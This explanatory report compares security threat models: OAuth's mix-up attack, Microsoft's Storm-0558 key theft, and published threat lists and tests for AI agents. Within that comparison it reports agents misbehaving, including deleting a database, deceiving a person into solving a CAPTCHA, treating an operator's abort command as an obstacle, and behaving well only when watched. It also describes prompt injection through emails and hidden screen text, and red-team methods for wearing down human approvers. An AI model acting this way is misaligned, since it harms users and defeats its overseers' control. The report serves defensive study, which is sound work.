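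The attack works because the message in step 3 does not identify the provider that issued the code. The site can only rely on its own record, which the attacker has made wrong. The attacker does this without breaking encryption or guessing a secret, and the honest provider behaves as it should.

### The assumption that hid it

In 2013, Lodderstedt and colleagues considered that a provider might be dishonest. But they counted only three parties to the protocol, which makes it hard to include a second, honest provider. They also considered only sites tied to a particular deployment, and left out proposed extensions that let a site discover and register with providers automatically.

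Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues (2025) updated the threat model in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* and named the assumption behind these limits. OAuth's designers had expected sites to have fixed relationships with servers whose addresses the sites' developers knew in advance, and trust rested on those addresses. As OAuth spread, sites began to form these relationships while running, often with several providers, so the assumption no longer held.

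The mix-up attack therefore gets two grades. For sites that discover providers automatically, the grade is "excluded from scope". The attack also works against sites with a fixed list of providers if one provider is dishonest or compromised. For those sites the grade is "broad category only", because the 2013 document lists leaked codes and counterfeit providers but not this way of obtaining a code.

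Fett and colleagues credit Bansal and others with an earlier attack of the same class as the mix-up attack, described for particular social networks. Fett and colleagues showed that the problem was in the standard and not just in implementers' mistakes. They demonstrated the mix-up attack on two real pieces of login software, so it counts here as an attack shown to be possible and not as a realized harm.

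Their fix was for each provider to identify itself when it returns the user to the site. By the time they published, the OAuth working group had confirmed the attack and drafted a standard with this fix. In 2025, Lodderstedt and colleagues required every site that can use more than one provider to defend against the attack. They preferred the same fix, in which the site compares the provider's identifier with its own record and stops if they differ. The fallback is a separate return address for each provider, which an attacker may be able to get around by registering a new site with the honest provider.

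The 2025 document also replaced the 2013 document's loosely described attacker with five explicit types. One type can run its own provider alongside honest ones, which the mix-up attack requires.

Lodderstedt and colleagues also report that attackers were still exploiting known weaknesses in OAuth software. The 2013 document had already discussed most of these weaknesses, so a more complete list would not have prevented those attacks. Lodderstedt and colleagues responded with more specific recommendations and easier defenses. For example, providers must now compare return addresses character by character (with one narrow exception), because the flexible matching that some had used was easy to get wrong.

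Fett and colleagues eventually proved that OAuth with their fixes met their definitions of security. The proof covers only what their model contains, and they warn that it does not extend directly to OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. Researchers have kept finding threats, and in December 2025 Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues drafted *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* to cover those discovered since the January guidance. Some of this work matters for AI agents. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), which concerns servers that connect agents to outside tools, cites two classes of attack on OAuth that researchers published in 2025.

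### An old key and a boundary that did not hold

In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government, read email at 22 organizations and in 503 related personal accounts. It took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The main public report is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The US government established the Board in 2022 as a public-private panel to investigate major cyber incidents.

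The intruders forged login tokens. When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token and signs it with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and then trusts the token. Anyone with the key can therefore make a token for any account it covers. Storm-0558 had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts.

That key should no longer have worked by 2023. Companies regularly replace, or rotate, their signing keys so that stolen ones stop working. Microsoft had automated rotation for its enterprise accounts but still rotated consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but that year it stopped rotating consumer keys entirely after a major cloud outage linked to manual rotation. The 2016 key stayed valid, and Microsoft had no automatic alerts to tell the responsible teams how old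 the active keys were.

Microsoft managed consumer and enterprise keys in separate systems, so even a valid consumer key should not have opened government mailboxes. A data-flow diagram would show a trust boundary between the two systems. But at customers' request, Microsoft had provided a single place where software could look up the active keys of both. It did not adequately update the code libraries that checked tokens, so some applications could not tell the two kinds of key apart. One of these, the mail service, accepted enterprise-account tokens signed with a consumer key. Microsoft did not know about the flaw until the investigation.

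The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, using an alert its staff had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert relied on a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium license.

How the group got the key remains unknown. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break encryption. In September 2023 it announced that the most probable source was a crash dump, a file that records a program's memory when it fails. Soon afterwards it realized that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the announcement until March 2024. It also had no logs that could settle the question. Without knowing how the key was stolen, we can't judge whether a threat model anticipated the theft.

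The use of the stolen key is easier to grade, although the Cyber Safety Review Board bases its account on Microsoft's practices and does not set out a threat model for the identity system. Retirement dates and separate key systems limit what a thief can do with a key. Microsoft suspended the first control and undermined the second with a later feature, so both failures fit "controlled, but the control failed". A forged token is also a clear case of spoofing, the first item in Microsoft's own STRIDE checklist.

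### "Preventable", in hindsight

The Board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". According to the Board, the 2016 key would not have worked in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating keys, finished automating the process or set up alerts for old keys. No government department would have lost email this way if consumer keys had not given access to enterprise accounts. Microsoft itself could probably have stopped or detected the intrusion if it had checked for tokens that its own systems could not have produced.

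Arguments like this are vulnerable to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know that it happened. Each condition in the chain was chosen because of what Storm-0558 did. In 2021, managers were weighing a recent outage against a theft that might never happen. The Board acknowledges that any one of the failings "might be understandable" on its own. Leaving key rotation off for two years without a replacement is harder to excuse.

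Microsoft's investigators considered 46 hypotheses about how the thieves got the key, even though they already knew which key it was and what the thieves had done with it. Without that hindsight, an analyst in 2020 would have had to consider dozens of routes for every important key in the company, along with every threat that didn't involve keys.

The Board's comparison with other companies is better evidence, because those companies acted before 2023. Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign that industry researchers link to Storm-0558, had targeted Google and more than two dozen other companies, and the attackers showed an interest in login systems. Google then began recording many of the tokens it issued, so it could reject any it had not issued, and automated key rotation where possible. Amazon's cloud service uses narrowly limited keys to sign individual requests. The Board says all the other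 major cloud providers had worked on the danger of key theft. The comparison shows that the threat was foreseeable and defenses were feasible, but not that a competitor would have kept Storm-0558 out. The Board drew its recommended practices from several companies, and says only that at least one major provider used each of them.

Anderson made a similar judgment about cash machines, writing that "with hindsight, it could have been predicted" that people would misuse complicated security equipment. He cited Russian soldiers in the First World War who gave up on ciphers that were too hard to use. After almost any failure, someone searching through history can find a parallel like this. The New York receipt fraud is much stronger evidence that the failure could have been foreseen, because it used the same trick against the same weakness several years earlier.

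These three cases cannot show how often threat models fail. People investigated these systems because something had gone wrong or because many users depended on them. Nobody would have investigated a bank or protocol with equally poor assumptions but no visible trouble.

### Five kinds of blind spot

The failures had different causes, and they call for different remedies.

| Blind spot | Example | What could have revealed it |
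|---|---|---|
| Wrong adversary | Cash-machine designers prepared for expert codebreakers, but clerks and men in queues did the stealing | A study of actual frauds |
| Component assumed safe | OAuth's authors left the type of redirect open, and with one type the browser passes on the user's password | Analysis of the protocol together with real browser behavior |
| Expired assumption | OAuth sites began to deal with providers that their developers had not known in advance | A new analysis when the system gains a new kind of participant |
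| Failure in operation | Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer keys | An alert when a control stops running |
| No route for incident reports | Banks turned away customers who complained | Central records and independent investigation |

A single failure can involve several of these. Microsoft's engineers relied on code libraries to tell two kinds of key apart, so the libraries were a component assumed safe. An assumption had also expired, because that reliance became dangerous only when the company listed both kinds of key in one place. Cash-machine security became outdated in a similar way, since its designers chose their approach when few machines were networked.

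Brainstorming more threats helps mainly when analysts have considered the wrong adversary or have not examined a component. It helps little when an assumption has expired, because their analysis may have been right when they wrote it. They would have to record the assumption and notice when it stops being true. Operational failures need monitoring, because the threat is already on the list and someone has chosen a control.

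The lack of a route for incident reports lets the other blind spots persist, though it causes no failure by itself. OAuth had a route that worked. Fett and colleagues reported their attacks, the working group invited them to present the findings, and Daniel Fett later co-wrote the 2025 guidance. Anderson wanted a more formal route, modeled on safety engineering. Designers would list every way a system could fail, including every relevant incident reported, and operators would report all new incidents to both the manufacturer and the body that certified the equipment.

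Such reports are useful only if the operator can work out what happened. Microsoft could not explain how its key was stolen, so its engineers could not know whether attackers could still get in the same way. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to their signing keys and keep those logs for at least two years after a key expires.

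## The published threat lists for AI agents and the adversaries they assume

OAuth's 2013 threat model gave everyone who built on the protocol the same list of threats to consider. Teams that build AI agents can start from several such documents. The main publishers are OWASP, a nonprofit that produces free guidance on software security; the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association; MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government; and Microsoft. Their documents describe agents hijacked by prompt injection in detail, but they have much less on misaligned agents and very little on careless users.

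### OWASP's seventeen threats

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) is a catalog of threats to agents built on language models. The first edition, from February 2025, had 15 threats. Version 1.1, from December 2025, has 17, with scenarios and recommended controls for each. The contributors, most of whom work for software and security companies, drew on earlier lists by NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, academics and vendors. The reviewers included researchers from NIST and the Alan Turing Institute.

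An analyst begins by asking six questions about the agent, each of which leads to a group of threats. Here are the questions, with answers for the email agent.

| Question | Email agent | Threats to consider if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent decide its own steps? | Yes | Goal manipulation, misaligned behavior, untraceable actions |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | Arguable | Memory poisoning, cascading hallucinations |
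| Does it act through tools? | Yes | Tool misuse, privilege compromise, resource overload, code attacks, abuse of agent protocols, supply-chain compromise |
| Does it rely on authentication? | Yes | Identity spoofing |
| Does it need people in order to work? | Yes | Overwhelmed reviewers, manipulated users |
| Does it work with other agents? | No | Poisoned messages between agents, human attacks on groups of agents, rogue agents |

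The second answer is a matter of judgment. OWASP defines memory as information an agent keeps from previous runs or from earlier steps in the same run, and the email agent has no such store. But a stranger's message can sit in the mailbox for a month before the agent reads it, so the mailbox can carry an attack from one session to another, much as a memory would. An analyst who answers "no" is left with 12 threats to consider, not including memory poisoning.

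The catalog does not rank its 12 threats by likelihood or severity, so the analyst also has to decide which ones deserve money and attention. OWASP deliberately leaves out threats that are not specific to agents and refers readers to its other guides for those, so a team that used this document alone would have no reason to look for an ordinary flaw in the mail server.

### Two incidents, each under two headings

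In December 2025, OWASP also published a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP (2025) attributes the list to more than 100 contributors and over a year of research and review. The ten risks are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. OWASP was still using the list in August 2026, when it mapped its newest list for language-model applications to these ten risks.

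*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) illustrates six of its ten entries with a named incident or demonstrated attack. Its project leads released version 1.1 of the longer catalog at the same time and synchronized it with the Top 10, but the two documents classify the same incidents differently.

In one of these incidents, an attacker added a prompt to wipe the user's system to the source code of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, and Amazon unknowingly shipped it. The catalog lists this under supply-chain compromise, while the Top 10 announcement lists it under tool misuse. In the other incident, Replit's coding agent deleted a database. The catalog also lists this as a supply-chain compromise, but the announcement uses it as the example of a rogue agent.

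The label matters more for Replit, because it affects which control an analyst would choose. An analyst worried about the supply chain would check signatures on plugins and updates, while one worried about rogue agents would monitor the agent's behavior. OWASP attributes the deletion partly to poor separation between test and production environments. That is a mistake by whoever set up the system, and neither label would lead an analyst to look for it.

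### MAESTRO and ATLAS

The Cloud Security Alliance published MAESTRO, a method for finding threats, in February 2025. It divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. The analyst assigns each part of the system to a layer, looks for threats within each layer, and then looks for threats that cross layers. In the email agent, the language model belongs to foundation models, the mailbox to data operations, and the log to evaluation and observability. A stranger's email that gets the agent to falsify its log would cross several layers.

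This last step could catch the whole-system threats that analysts tend to miss with STRIDE alone. OWASP calls MAESTRO a comprehensive extension of STRIDE and recommends that teams consider it. OWASP did not organize its own catalog around MAESTRO, partly because formal methods can put off newcomers and partly because MAESTRO also covers ordinary software and machine-learning threats. An analyst can use the layers to decide where to look, but she still has to decide who might cause harm there, since any of the four adversaries could get the salary file out through the same layer.

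MITRE's ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a public, continually updated knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. It is organized as a table, following the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalog of ordinary cyberattacks. Each column covers one of an attacker's successive aims, such as reconnaissance, initial access or exfiltration, and lists techniques for achieving it. Case studies of real attacks and security exercises show which techniques attackers combined. An analyst can trace a plausible attack across the columns and look for places where a security control would interrupt it.

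ATLAS is well suited to describing an outsider who steals an access token or plants an instruction in an email. It has no natural place for an employee who mistypes an address, because she does no reconnaissance and has no goal that a control could block.

### Microsoft's taxonomy after a year of attacks

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published a taxonomy of failure modes in agents. The team compiled it from interviews with practitioners, threat modeling across companies and its own early experience. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (Microsoft, 2025) recommends using the taxonomy to probe a system before launch and to plan realistic multi-step attacks.

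Microsoft published the second version in June 2026, after the team had spent twelve months attacking deployed agents. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that the results "confirmed some predictions, falsified others" and revealed failures that nobody on the team had anticipated. Few publishers of threat lists have reported so openly on how well their own predictions held up.

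The weakness that red teamers exploited most consistently, bypassing human approval, was already in the first version. They wore reviewers down with requests or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. In several tests, an outside message led to data theft or spread the attack to other systems without any human action after the agent was started. One of the seven new categories, visual attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen, had no counterpart in the first version. In these attacks, the agent can follow instructions hidden in text too small for a person to read.

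These results are weaker evidence of foresight than they appear. The red team chose what to try, and people who have just written a taxonomy are likely to try what is in it. A red team also plays the attacker, so a year of its work could hardly show how often employees misdirect an agent by accident. All seven new categories concern attacks or weaknesses that help an attacker, although the first version did include some safety failures that need no attacker, such as "misinterpretation of instructions".

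Microsoft advises developers to ask whether each category of failure can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it. Identifying the conditions takes the most judgment because they depend on the particular agent's permissions and data.

### An entry that ignores the cause

One entry in OWASP's older list for language-model applications does not require an attacker. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers damaging actions that follow from a model's faulty output, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The cause could be an injected instruction, a badly written but benign prompt, or a poor model.

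The analyst looks for three faults in the system around the model. An agent has excessive functionality if its tools can do things the job does not require, as when a tool for reading documents can also delete them. It has excessive permissions if its account on another system has more rights than the job needs. It has excessive autonomy if it can take high-impact actions without anyone's approval.

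OWASP's example closely resembles the email agent used here. An assistant summarizes a person's incoming mail through a plugin that can also send messages, and an attacker sends an email instructing the assistant to find sensitive information and forward it. OWASP suggests a plugin that can only read mail, a read-only login, or a rule that the user must personally press "send". Limiting how fast the assistant can send messages would reduce the damage but not prevent the attack.

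Making the agent read-only would stop it from emailing the salary file to anyone, whether the leak would have been caused by a stranger's message, a misaligned model or a mistyped address. But our employee uses the agent to send replies. OWASP tells developers to grant only the minimum necessary permissions, but someone still has to decide which permissions are necessary.

If the agent can still send messages, the remaining controls work better against some causes than others. An employee who has to approve every message would probably notice a salary file attached to a reply about Thursday's meeting, but she might not notice an address she mistyped herself. OWASP also recommends that other systems check each request against the user's rights. This stops an agent from opening files the user isn't allowed to see, but it wouldn't protect the salary file, which the employee is allowed to see.

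In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list that also draws on records of real incidents. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners considered it a much larger threat than before.

### Entries for the four adversaries

The table lists the closest entry in each document for each of the four adversaries. It omits MAESTRO because MAESTRO's layers do not distinguish between these adversaries.

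| Document | Outside attacker | Injected agent | Misaligned agent | Careless user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, agentic threats, version 1.1 | "Identity Spoofing & Impersonation" | "Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation" | "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors" | None |
| Sotiropoulos and colleagues, agentic Top 10 | "Identity & Privilege Abuse" | "Agent Goal Hijack" | "Rogue Agents" | None; "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" is closest |
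| OWASP, Excessive Agency, 2025 | None, if he bypasses the model | "direct/indirect prompt injection" | Covered by "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction" | "poorly-engineered benign prompts" |
| MITRE ATLAS | "Valid Accounts" | "LLM Prompt Injection" | None | None |
| Microsoft, taxonomy, both versions | "Agentic Supply Chain Compromise" | "Cross-domain prompt injection" | "Prioritization leading to user safety issues" | In part, "misinterpretation of instructions" |

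Agreement between the documents is not independent confirmation. Sotiropoulos and colleagues note that Microsoft's taxonomy refers to OWASP's catalog, and two leaders of Microsoft's red team sat on the expert board that reviewed the Top 10. If the same circle of specialists overlooked a kind of failure, it could easily be missing from all of their lists.

Readers can also tell little from an entry's title about how much help it offers. OWASP's catalog lists five scenarios for the misaligned agent, as many as for goal manipulation. In one, a trading agent breaks regulations to meet a profit target. In another, an agent tricks a person into solving a CAPTCHA by claiming to have impaired vision. In a third, a military drone treats its operator's abort command as an obstacle, although the US Air Force officer who told that story in 2023 later said it was a thought experiment. The scenarios describe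 the agent's motive and actions but mostly leave out the access that made those actions possible, which an engineer needs to know to choose a control.

The injection scenarios are easier to act on. In one, an email instructs a workplace assistant to search for sensitive data and show the user a link containing it, and the data leaks when the user clicks the link. This identifies how the attack enters, which tools it uses and how the data leaves, so an engineer could block it at any of those points.

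OWASP's definition of misalignment is also inconsistent. The main table describes it as arising "without direct malicious input", but a few pages later the definition includes attackers who exploit prompt injection. The catalog ends with three worked threat models, for a workplace assistant, a home security system and an expense-claims agent. Each has an entry for misaligned behavior, and in two of them an attacker causes it. The Top 10 also mixes the two cases. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes the list's entry on rogue agents as "compromised or misaligned agents", which groups agents that someone has taken over with agents that misbehave without an attacker.

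Only two of the 30 entries in the three threat models describe harm without an attacker. Both are in the home security example, where the system invents a false safety threshold and approves suspicious visitors to avoid complaints from the user. The workplace assistant is the closest match to our email agent. Eight of its eleven entries begin with an injected instruction, and the other three also involve an attacker.

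The controls show the same imbalance. OWASP groups goal manipulation, misaligned behavior and untraceable actions under one set of measures, whose stated goal begins with preventing attackers from manipulating the agent. One measure is to detect unintended shifts in the agent's behavior or goals. That could catch an agent that suddenly starts following a stranger's instructions, but an agent that was misaligned from the start might show no shift. OWASP also recommends training models to refuse harmful tasks, which a company that rents its model from a supplier usually cannot do. OWASP acknowledges that work on this threat is at an early stage. Some of its general controls would still help, especially tamper-proof logs and isolated environments for running tools.

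The catalog has no controls specifically for careless users, but some of its controls against attackers help careless users too. Microsoft's 2026 update recommends that approval requests describe the actual tool call instead of repeating the agent's summary, to stop a compromised agent from disguising its actions. The same design would show the employee the file name and the full address before anything left the company, giving her a chance to catch her mistake.

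### NVIDIA's research agent

NVIDIA has published a threat model for one of its own agents, the AI-Q Research Assistant, which produces reports through a sequence of reasoning and tool-use steps. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera tested the agent. The threat model has 22 threat scenarios with 21 attacks for each, or 462 combinations.

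The team attached probes to the agent's workflow. Some insert an attack at a chosen point, and others measure its effect at several later stages. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to put a fraudulent link in the agent's report. The instruction could carry over into the agent's notes, then into a draft, and finally into the finished report. The report alone would show whether the attack had worked, but a tester who checks each stage also learns where a failed attack stopped, and whether a safeguard blocked it or the agent happened to drop that source.

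This makes the threat model much more specific than the published lists. A heading such as "memory poisoning" becomes a particular text inserted at a particular point, with a test for whether the attack succeeded. The team could then repeat the attacks with defenses in place and compare the results.

Ghosh and colleagues released records of 10,796 runs.

| Runs | Without defenses | With defenses |
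|---|---|---|
| Security attacks | 2,596 | 2,600 |
| Content-safety attacks | 2,200 | 2,200 |

The remaining 1,200 records are 800 more attacks and 400 harmless runs, so about 96 percent of all the records involve an attack on the agent. The attacker is either a hostile user or someone who plants text for the agent to read. The scenarios therefore include prompt injection, but no careless users and no agents that are misaligned without an attacker's help.

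The framework itself is broader, because Ghosh and colleagues define safety to include harm from misalignment and system error. They give examples that involve no attacker. In one, a user asks an agent to "plan my day efficiently" and it cancels her doctor's appointment. In another, an agent that collects information from the web starts negotiating aggressively with suppliers and impersonates a human without permission. The example closest to AI-Q's work is a research agent that makes up numbers for a medical report.

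There are practical reasons to test attacks first. A tester can write 21 versions of an injected instruction and replay them after every change to the system. Testing for carelessness requires realistic samples of the vague or mistaken requests that people make, and testing for misalignment requires situations that might lead the model to act against its instructions. A careless user also has fewer ways to do damage with an agent that only writes reports than with one that can delete files. Choosing the same scenarios would be harder to defend for a coding agent with access to a company's database.

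### Threats described and threats demonstrated

NVIDIA's experiments show that an analyst can test a listed threat on a working agent, but most entries in the published lists come without such a test. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies to compare the threats that researchers have described with those they have demonstrated. They sorted the threats into 32 families and recorded which part of the agent each family affects, which trust boundary it crosses, which security property it violates, and which kinds of agent system researchers have tried it on.

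They then examined 22 studies that carried out at least one attack on an agent and released code, prompts or data. The studies concentrated on prompt injection, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules), memory poisoning and attacks through tools. Far fewer covered failures of human oversight or compromises that persist across sessions. Sixteen studies tested single agents and six tested groups of agents.

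Baek and colleagues caution that these gaps may not exist in the field as a whole, because they excluded studies without public materials. They also required every study to include an attack, so the sample cannot show how often agents do harm without an attacker. Their taxonomy has a family for strategic misalignment, which includes models that behave well only when they think someone is watching. But they exclude general alignment failures and count such behavior only if an attacker induced it, somebody implanted it, or it is exploitable as a security failure.

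A demonstrated attack may still fall well short of causing real harm. Baek and colleagues distinguish three levels of success: changing what the model writes, changing the agent's plan or chosen action, and producing a verified change in an outside system. Researchers use the term "attack success rate" for results at all three levels. For example, the AgentDojo benchmark measures whether an agent given injected instructions completes the attacker's task in simulated email and banking systems. In another experiment, researchers intercepted messages between agents and counted how often the group gave altered answers to multiple-choice questions. A high rate in that experiment is weak evidence that an attacker could steal a file.

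There is even less evidence for the controls. OWASP recommends controls for all 17 of its threats, but only seven of the 22 studies tested any defense. Baek and colleagues add that this count does not account for how well those defenses worked or whether the attackers in the experiments could adapt to them.

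## The threat lists and agent tests checked against records of incidents

Published experiments show what an attacker could do to an agent, but comparing the threat lists with what has gone wrong in practice requires records of incidents. General collections such as the AI Incident Database describe who suffered what harm, but they don't consistently record how the incident began, what the agent could do or whether a safeguard worked. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) tried to record these details in *The Agent Incident Registry*, which contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026.

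### From 602 candidates to 487 records

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records, academic papers and the press, and found 602 candidates. Several sources often describe the same event, so the team looked for duplicates by checking for shared identifiers or quotations, matching vendors and dates, and similar titles. A curator reviewed every proposed match, and the team merged 115 duplicates.

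Kumar and colleagues added a candidate to the registry only if they could retrieve a web page about it and quote a passage that established the event or vulnerability. They preferred pages by the vendor, the researcher, a court or a regulator. For 30 records they had to rely on secondary reports, and they labeled these records as medium confidence. They left another 52 leads out of all the statistics because those leads had no retrievable source. The rule ensures that somebody made each claim in public, but the team did not reproduce the attacks or confirm every detail.

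Each record covers one event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability, however many people it affected. A malware campaign with thousands of victims therefore counts the same as the deletion of one company's database.

### Realized harm and demonstrated attacks

The registry separates realized harms, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrations, in which someone only showed that an attack was possible. A working attack on a live product still counts as a demonstration if it hurt nobody. By this rule, the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot was a demonstration, and Replit's database deletion was a realized harm.

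Kumar and colleagues also sort records by how the event came to light. An "in the wild" record is an attack or attempt that someone observed in use. A "safety failure" has no trigger supplied by an adversary, so it is a no-attacker failure in this report's terms. A responsible disclosure is a report of a flaw in a shipped product, and a research demonstration is an event that researchers staged themselves. The last two columns of the table cover only events in which a generative system, such as a language model, itself took the action. Their figures are sums from a more detailed breakdown in the paper.

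| How the event came to light | All records | With realized harm | Generative agent acted | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in the wild | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| No-attacker failure | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 336 | 81 |

The few disclosures and demonstrations that did real harm are odd cases. In one demonstration, attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not agreed to take part. In one disclosure, someone used an exposed release token to publish an unauthorized version of a software package.

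Kumar and colleagues emphasize the 92 failures that had no attacker, but fewer than half of these involve an AI agent in the sense used here. The paper's figures imply that 44 came from physical machines whose control systems are not generative. In another ten, the AI did not take the harmful action itself, as when a person acts on its output. A generative agent acted in the remaining 38, and harm occurred in 34 of those.

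### Why these are not failure rates

Whether an incident in the table involved harm depends largely on how it became public. People usually hear about an agent's mistake because it hurt somebody, and about a vulnerability because a researcher reported it, often before any attacker had used it. So although 184 of the 487 incidents (38 percent) did real harm, the table doesn't establish how often agent incidents do harm in general, or that agents are most dangerous when nobody is attacking them. If researchers had published twice as many disclosures with the same results, the overall share would have dropped from 38 to 27 percent without any agent becoming safer.

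Calculating a failure rate also requires a denominator, such as the number of agents in use or tasks attempted. The registry has none, and Kumar and colleagues say it cannot be used to estimate how common incidents are or which vendors are riskier.

A single publisher can change the figures noticeably. Of the 336 records in which a generative agent acted, 24 percent involved realized harm. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336, none with realized harm, and excluding it raises the share to 31 percent. Excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40 percent. The team searched in English, so it may also have missed events reported in other languages.

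The share of records with realized harm rises with autonomy, but differences in the kinds of records may explain much of the rise. The share is 8 percent for assistants, 8 percent for agents that need approval, 24 percent for semi-autonomous agents and 54 percent for fully autonomous ones. Most of the records on assistants are disclosures and demonstrations, while more than half of those on fully autonomous agents are attacks in the wild or no-attacker failures. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalog as if each group had the same mix of the four classes, and got 42, 41, 34 and 45 percent. Some of the groups are tiny, so the adjusted figures do not show that autonomy is harmless.

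The registry is better evidence that a kind of failure exists than of how common it is. It documents 81 cases in which a generative agent acted and somebody was harmed, and 34 of them (42 percent) involved no attacker. In OWASP's three worked threat models for agents, only two of 30 entries describe harm without an attacker. Comparing those two shares exaggerates how much the threat models missed, because controls keep some attacks out of the registry, successful attackers try to stay hidden, and spectacular mistakes by well-known products attract reporters. Even so, 34 documented cases justify more than two entries.

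### Why every record fits OWASP's list

Kumar and colleagues also matched their records to the ten risks in OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications. They judged 36 records out of scope, mostly failures of perception or planning in non-generative machines, and matched each of the other 451 to at least one of the ten risks. A reader could take this to mean that OWASP's list anticipated every software-agent failure in the registry.

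The result shows only that the ten headings are broad enough to cover every such record. Tool misuse covers an agent using a legitimate tool unsafely within its privileges, and the rogue agents heading covers an agent acting harmfully outside its intended function or authorized scope. Together they include most of the harmful things an agent could do. The employee's mistyped address could go under tool misuse, but reading that heading beforehand would not have led anyone to check addresses.

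The codes also overlap, and 350 of the 451 records have more than one. Records have 2.14 codes on average (964 in total), and the average code applies to about a fifth of the records.

For 175 records, every code came from rules the team had written for the purpose. Another 271 kept at least one code a curator had chosen earlier, and five depend on explicit exceptions. A second person reviewed the registry's existing labels with those labels in view, so Kumar and colleagues report no measure of agreement between coders. Agreement could well be low, since OWASP's own two documents put the Replit deletion under different headings.

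The registry also includes events from before OWASP published the list in December 2025, and these cannot test whether the list anticipates failures. A fair test would use only later events and have several coders grade them independently. Kumar and colleagues use the codes as an index for finding similar cases and did not attempt such a test. They warn that complete coverage "is not independent validation".

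### The InjecAgent audit

The registry's main practical use is to find gaps in tests of agents. Kumar and colleagues tried this on InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark by Qiusi Zhan and colleagues. InjecAgent pairs 17 tools that a user's agent might call with 62 attacks, for a total of 1,054 cases. In every case, the tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction, much as the email agent's mailbox might return a stranger's message asking for the salary file.

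All 1,054 cases therefore have an attacker, and all of them use the same kind of attack. The registry divides agents into 12 "surfaces", or places where trouble can arise. InjecAgent's tools correspond to three of these:

| Surface | InjecAgent cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace assistants | 434 | 41.2% |
| Browser agents | 434 | 41.2% |
| Coding agents | 186 | 17.6% |
| The other nine, including memory stores, plugins and groups of agents | 0 | 0% |

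The figure of three surfaces depends on the matching method. InjecAgent runs all its cases in one generic test program, which would belong under a single surface in the registry, agent frameworks. Kumar and colleagues instead matched each tool to the kind of product it resembles.

InjecAgent tests only prompt injection. That is hardly a fault, since Zhan and colleagues built it for that purpose, but it would be a mistake to treat a good score as evidence that an agent is safe in general. Kumar and colleagues audited only this benchmark, so they did not measure how much of the gap other tests fill. They note that the security cases in AgentDojo are also staged attacks, and that another benchmark, AgentHarm, tests whether agents refuse harmful requests.

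Kumar and colleagues suggest testing for failures that involve no attacker by varying the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and its ability to recover, without adding any hostile text. For the email agent, a tester could put two colleagues with the same surname in the address book, withdraw access to a folder halfway through a task, or make the mail server report an error after sending a message. The test would check whether the agent wrote to the wrong person, looked for a way around the missing permission, or sent the message twice.

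Kumar and colleagues work at Anaconda, a software company. They disclose that it sells agent-security products and call this a conflict of interest relevant to both collecting and coding the incidents. Such a company benefits if incidents look numerous and existing tests look incomplete. The team is also already using the registry to generate scenarios for its own method of testing agents. Others can easily check the count of InjecAgent's cases, but labeling individual incidents takes more judgment. The team planned a correction process independent of Anaconda, but it was not yet running when they froze the data.

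### OWASP's vote and its incident data

OWASP has used incident data to help rank threats. Earlier editions of its Top 10 for language-model applications relied on practitioners' judgment. For the August 2026 edition, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the project had used automated classifiers to process the records and found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. He said it was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence its decisions.

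SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the new order of the risks, shown here beside the ranks from the 2025 edition.

| Risk | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
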